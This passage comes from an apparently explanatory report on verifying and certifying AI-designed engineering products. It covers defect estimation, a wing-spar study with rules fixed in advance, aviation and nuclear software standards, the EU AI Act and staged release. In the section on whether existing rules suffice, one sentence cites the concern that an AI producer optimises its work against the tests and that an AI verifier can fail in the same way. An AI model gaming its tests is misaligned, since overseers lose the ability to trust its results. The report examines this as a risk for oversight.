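The estimated total is 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25. The teams have found 23 different defects, so they would conclude that two remain, when 17 actually remain. If the teams instead divide the work and look in different places, their lists overlap less and the estimate is too high. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) describes both kinds of dependence in counts of employers with vacancies.

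Two teams that use the same AI model are likely to share blind spots, so a developer should treat their estimate of the number of defects as a minimum. Planting a few defects before either team begins would help, because a planted defect that both teams miss reveals a blind spot that can't be seen from their lists of found defects.

### Fixing the rules before seeing the result

People tend to judge evidence more leniently when they want a design to pass. In October 2026, Tan proposed a framework for deciding in advance, for each step of an engineering project, what AI may do and what evidence will count. The table lists the possible arrangements and how many of the 17 steps in the wing-spar study used each.

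| Who does the work | What lets the result through | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| AI, with a checking program | The program accepts it | 1 |
| AI, with a statistical filter | Its score passes a threshold set from many similar cases | 0 |
| AI drafts, a person decides | A named person accepts the draft | 4 |
| AI advises, a person does the work | A named person makes the decision | 6 |
| An established tool, without AI | The tool runs within its validated range | 6 |
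| People, without AI | The usual process | 0 |

The statistical filter needs a stream of similar cases, so it does not suit a single wing or a single hull.

The spar was a 2.4-metre aluminium segment with holes and stiffeners. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the program that drew it, without access to the checking program or a reference drawing. The model was allowed three attempts. If all three had failed, an engineer's program would have had to pass the same checks. The model's first attempt passed all 23 checks.

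Tan then calculated the stresses with an ordinary solver on meshes of 3,218, 12,152 and 47,046 elements. A finer mesh should barely change a reliable result, so the rule, fixed before the run, allowed the stresses to change by no more than 5% between the two finest meshes and the buckling results by no more than 1%.

| Result | Medium mesh | Fine mesh | Change, as a share of the fine value |
|---|---|---|---|
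| Stress in the flange | 182.6 MPa | 246.5 MPa | 25.9% |
| Stress in the stiffeners | 98.4 MPa | 117.8 MPa | 16.4% |
| Stress in the web | 177.5 MPa | 183.9 MPa | 3.5% |
| Lowest buckling factor | – | 4.8 | About 0.1% |

The design easily met the buckling requirement, a factor of at least 1.5. Two of the stresses were still rising as the mesh became finer, so their final values were unknown. Although both were well below the allowable value, the evaluation program did not pass them and left the decision to an engineer.

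Tan later found that the stress in the middle of the flange changed by only about 0.2%, which suggests that the problem was confined to the ends. This finding did not change the verdict because it was not part of the rule. If later findings could change the verdict, an engineer could keep redefining the stress until it passed.

The study is a better example of fixing rules in advance than of independence, because Tan approved the rules and made the final judgements alone. The buckling result also assumes a perfect shape, and nobody built the spar. A developer could use the same method but assign the rules, the checking program and the final judgement to different people.

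### What approval bodies require

DO-178C, the main standard for civil aviation software, sets more demanding checks and requires more of them to be independent as the consequences of a failure become more serious. A check is independent if it is done by someone other than the item's developer, or by a suitable tool. Sion and April compare this with IEEE 1012, a general verification standard that distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. A reviewer may be technically independent, using separate methods, but still report to a manager whose bonus depends on the release date.

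A companion standard, DO-330, covers the tools. As *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains, an organisation that relies on a tool's output without fully verifying it must first qualify the tool. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that checks software, lists what this involves: a statement of the tool's capabilities and limits, a plan for verifying it, a process for handling faults, and strict version control. Every release that changes the tool's capabilities may need to be qualified again.

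A language model that writes flight software would be hard to qualify, because its output varies and developers often replace the model. The practical alternative is to verify everything it writes as if a person had written it. Engineers also cannot rely solely on the results of an AI that checks software unless they qualify it.

In nuclear power, the main concern is that one software fault could disable several protection channels at once. The NRC's earlier policy required applicants to show that they had addressed such common-cause failures, and to analyse each postulated failure for every event in the plant's safety assessment. In August 2022, the agency's executive director proposed in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022) that applicants be allowed to use risk estimates to justify their level of protection, which could mean having no separate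 automatic backup of a different design.

The Commission expanded the policy in NRC's *SRM-SECY-22-0076* (2023). Reviewers now use NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), which concerns common failures caused by "latent design defects". This wording covers defects introduced by either a programmer or a language model. The newer option of omitting the backup needs care for AI-written software, because the applicant has to estimate how likely a shared defect is, and that probability is very hard to measure.

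Under the EU AI Act, an AI system that acts as a safety component of a product counts as high-risk if existing EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. Safety components used to run critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, can also count. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, keep logs, and provide for human oversight, accuracy and robustness. For aircraft, cars and marine equipment, the Act mostly leaves the detailed requirements to the laws for those products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

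None of these rules applies merely because an AI designed the product. The Act's duties for safety components do not apply to a steel hull, because the hull contains no AI system and a tool used only to design it is not one of its components. The nuclear policy applies to digital systems of any origin. DO-330 covers how engineers made the software, but it applies equally to ordinary code generators and language models.

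A turbine controller with fixed rules written by a language model may be an exception. The preamble to the AI Act excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons", and this controller does not clearly fit that exclusion. To be covered, though, it would still have to meet the Act's definition of an AI system, which requires a system to infer its outputs from its inputs. A controller that follows fixed rules probably does not do this.

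Guidance now being prepared also focuses on AI inside the product. Tan notes that the third issue of the European aviation regulator's paper on machine learning was still a proposal after a consultation that ran until August 2026. ED-324/ARP6983, a joint European and American standard for aircraft with machine-learning components, was still a draft in early October, with publication planned for the end of December.

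### Whether the existing rules are enough

One view is that regulators need no special rules for AI-designed systems, because a product is safe or unsafe regardless of who designed it. Existing standards require traceable requirements, independent checks and evidence about tools. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) states that no recorded commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure of software developed and certified under the DO-178 standards. Industry experience also suggests that AI-written work can fit into ordinary checks. In a pilot at the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO, described in *Generation and Verification* (2026), developers used an AI assistant's checking tool more than any of its other tools, and ran it on their own code as well as the assistant's.

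The aviation record is impressive, but how impressive depends on what counts as a software failure. In the 737 MAX crashes, the software responded to a faulty sensor, and a large part of the problem was an assumption about pilots.

Sion and April take the opposing view, arguing that the rules were written for human designers and do not account for a producer that optimises its work against the tests, or a verifier that may fail in the same way as the producer. Two legally and financially separate companies can use the same model, one to design a hull and the other to review it, and still meet the usual definition of independence. Regulators also tend to approve products one at a time, so they could miss a mistake that a single model has repeated across an industry.

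The second view is right that there is a gap, but the gap does not justify a separate approval system for everything AI designs. The existing rules mostly require the right evidence about a single product. The China Classification Society's approval of the floating foundation shows that an ordinary review can handle an AI-generated concept. However, regulators lack a record of which models, software and data produced the design, the tests and the review. Requiring that record would add little work. A regulator could then ask for different evidence where the same model was used for both the design and its tests or review, and trace every affected product if the model repeats an error.

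### Releasing a design in stages

A developer could install three foundations, run them for two years, then allow 20 more before lifting the limit. If all three survive, they provide only six platform-years of experience. By the 3/n rule, this is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.5 per platform per year, so survival alone is weak evidence that the design meets a target of 10⁻⁴.

Measurements are much more informative. If the simulator predicts a stress range of 50 megapascals at a weld in 8-metre waves and gauges record 60, engineers learn that the simulator is too low by a sixth of the true value without a platform having to fail. Because fatigue damage grows roughly with the cube of the stress, damage would build up about 73% faster than planned, and a weld that should use a third of its fatigue life in 25 years would use 58%. Engineers can correct the designs of the next 20 platforms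 before construction. The National Academies recommend a similar loop for machine-learning products, in which operators detect unfamiliar conditions and developers use them to extend the system.

Staging also helps with flaws that take years to appear. Two years of monitoring may not reveal a weld flaw that causes a crack after 15 years. But if the first three platforms are two years older than the rest, they should crack about two years earlier, which gives operators time to inspect and repair the others. The first platforms therefore need to face conditions at least as harsh as the later ones, because at a sheltered site they would crack later and give less warning, or none.

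Using more than one design limits how much an operator loses at once. A power grid that can manage without 15% of its capacity should get no more than 15% from any single design, so it needs at least seven designs. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to about 0.7%, but withdrawing that one would not cause a blackout. Seven designs also need seven test programmes, and each design builds up operating experience more slowly. The protection is much weaker if all seven come from the same model or use the same method for estimating waves.

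The developer, operator and regulator should agree on the conditions for withdrawal before release, when none of them has a deployed fleet to protect. For the floating foundation, these conditions could include the following.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Measured loads exceed the prediction by more than 10% | Stop new installations and recalculate |
| The same unexpected crack appears on two platforms | Inspect every platform of that design |
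| An error comes to light in the solver, the site data or the AI model used | Find and recheck every product that relied on it |
| A platform suffers a serious failure with no known cause | Remove crews, park the turbines and withdraw the design |

Someone outside the developer's company should have the power to enforce these conditions, because a company may dismiss its own evidence of danger. The operator of Fukushima Daiichi, for example, dismissed its own calculation of a tsunami much higher than the plant was designed to withstand.

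The agreement should also set the conditions for returning a withdrawn design to service. Engineers modified the Comet to guard against every suggested cause of its first Mediterranean crash, but a second crash followed. A stricter condition would require engineers to reproduce the failure in a test, correct the cause, and show that the corrected design survives the same test. If they could not reproduce the failure, the design would stay out of service.
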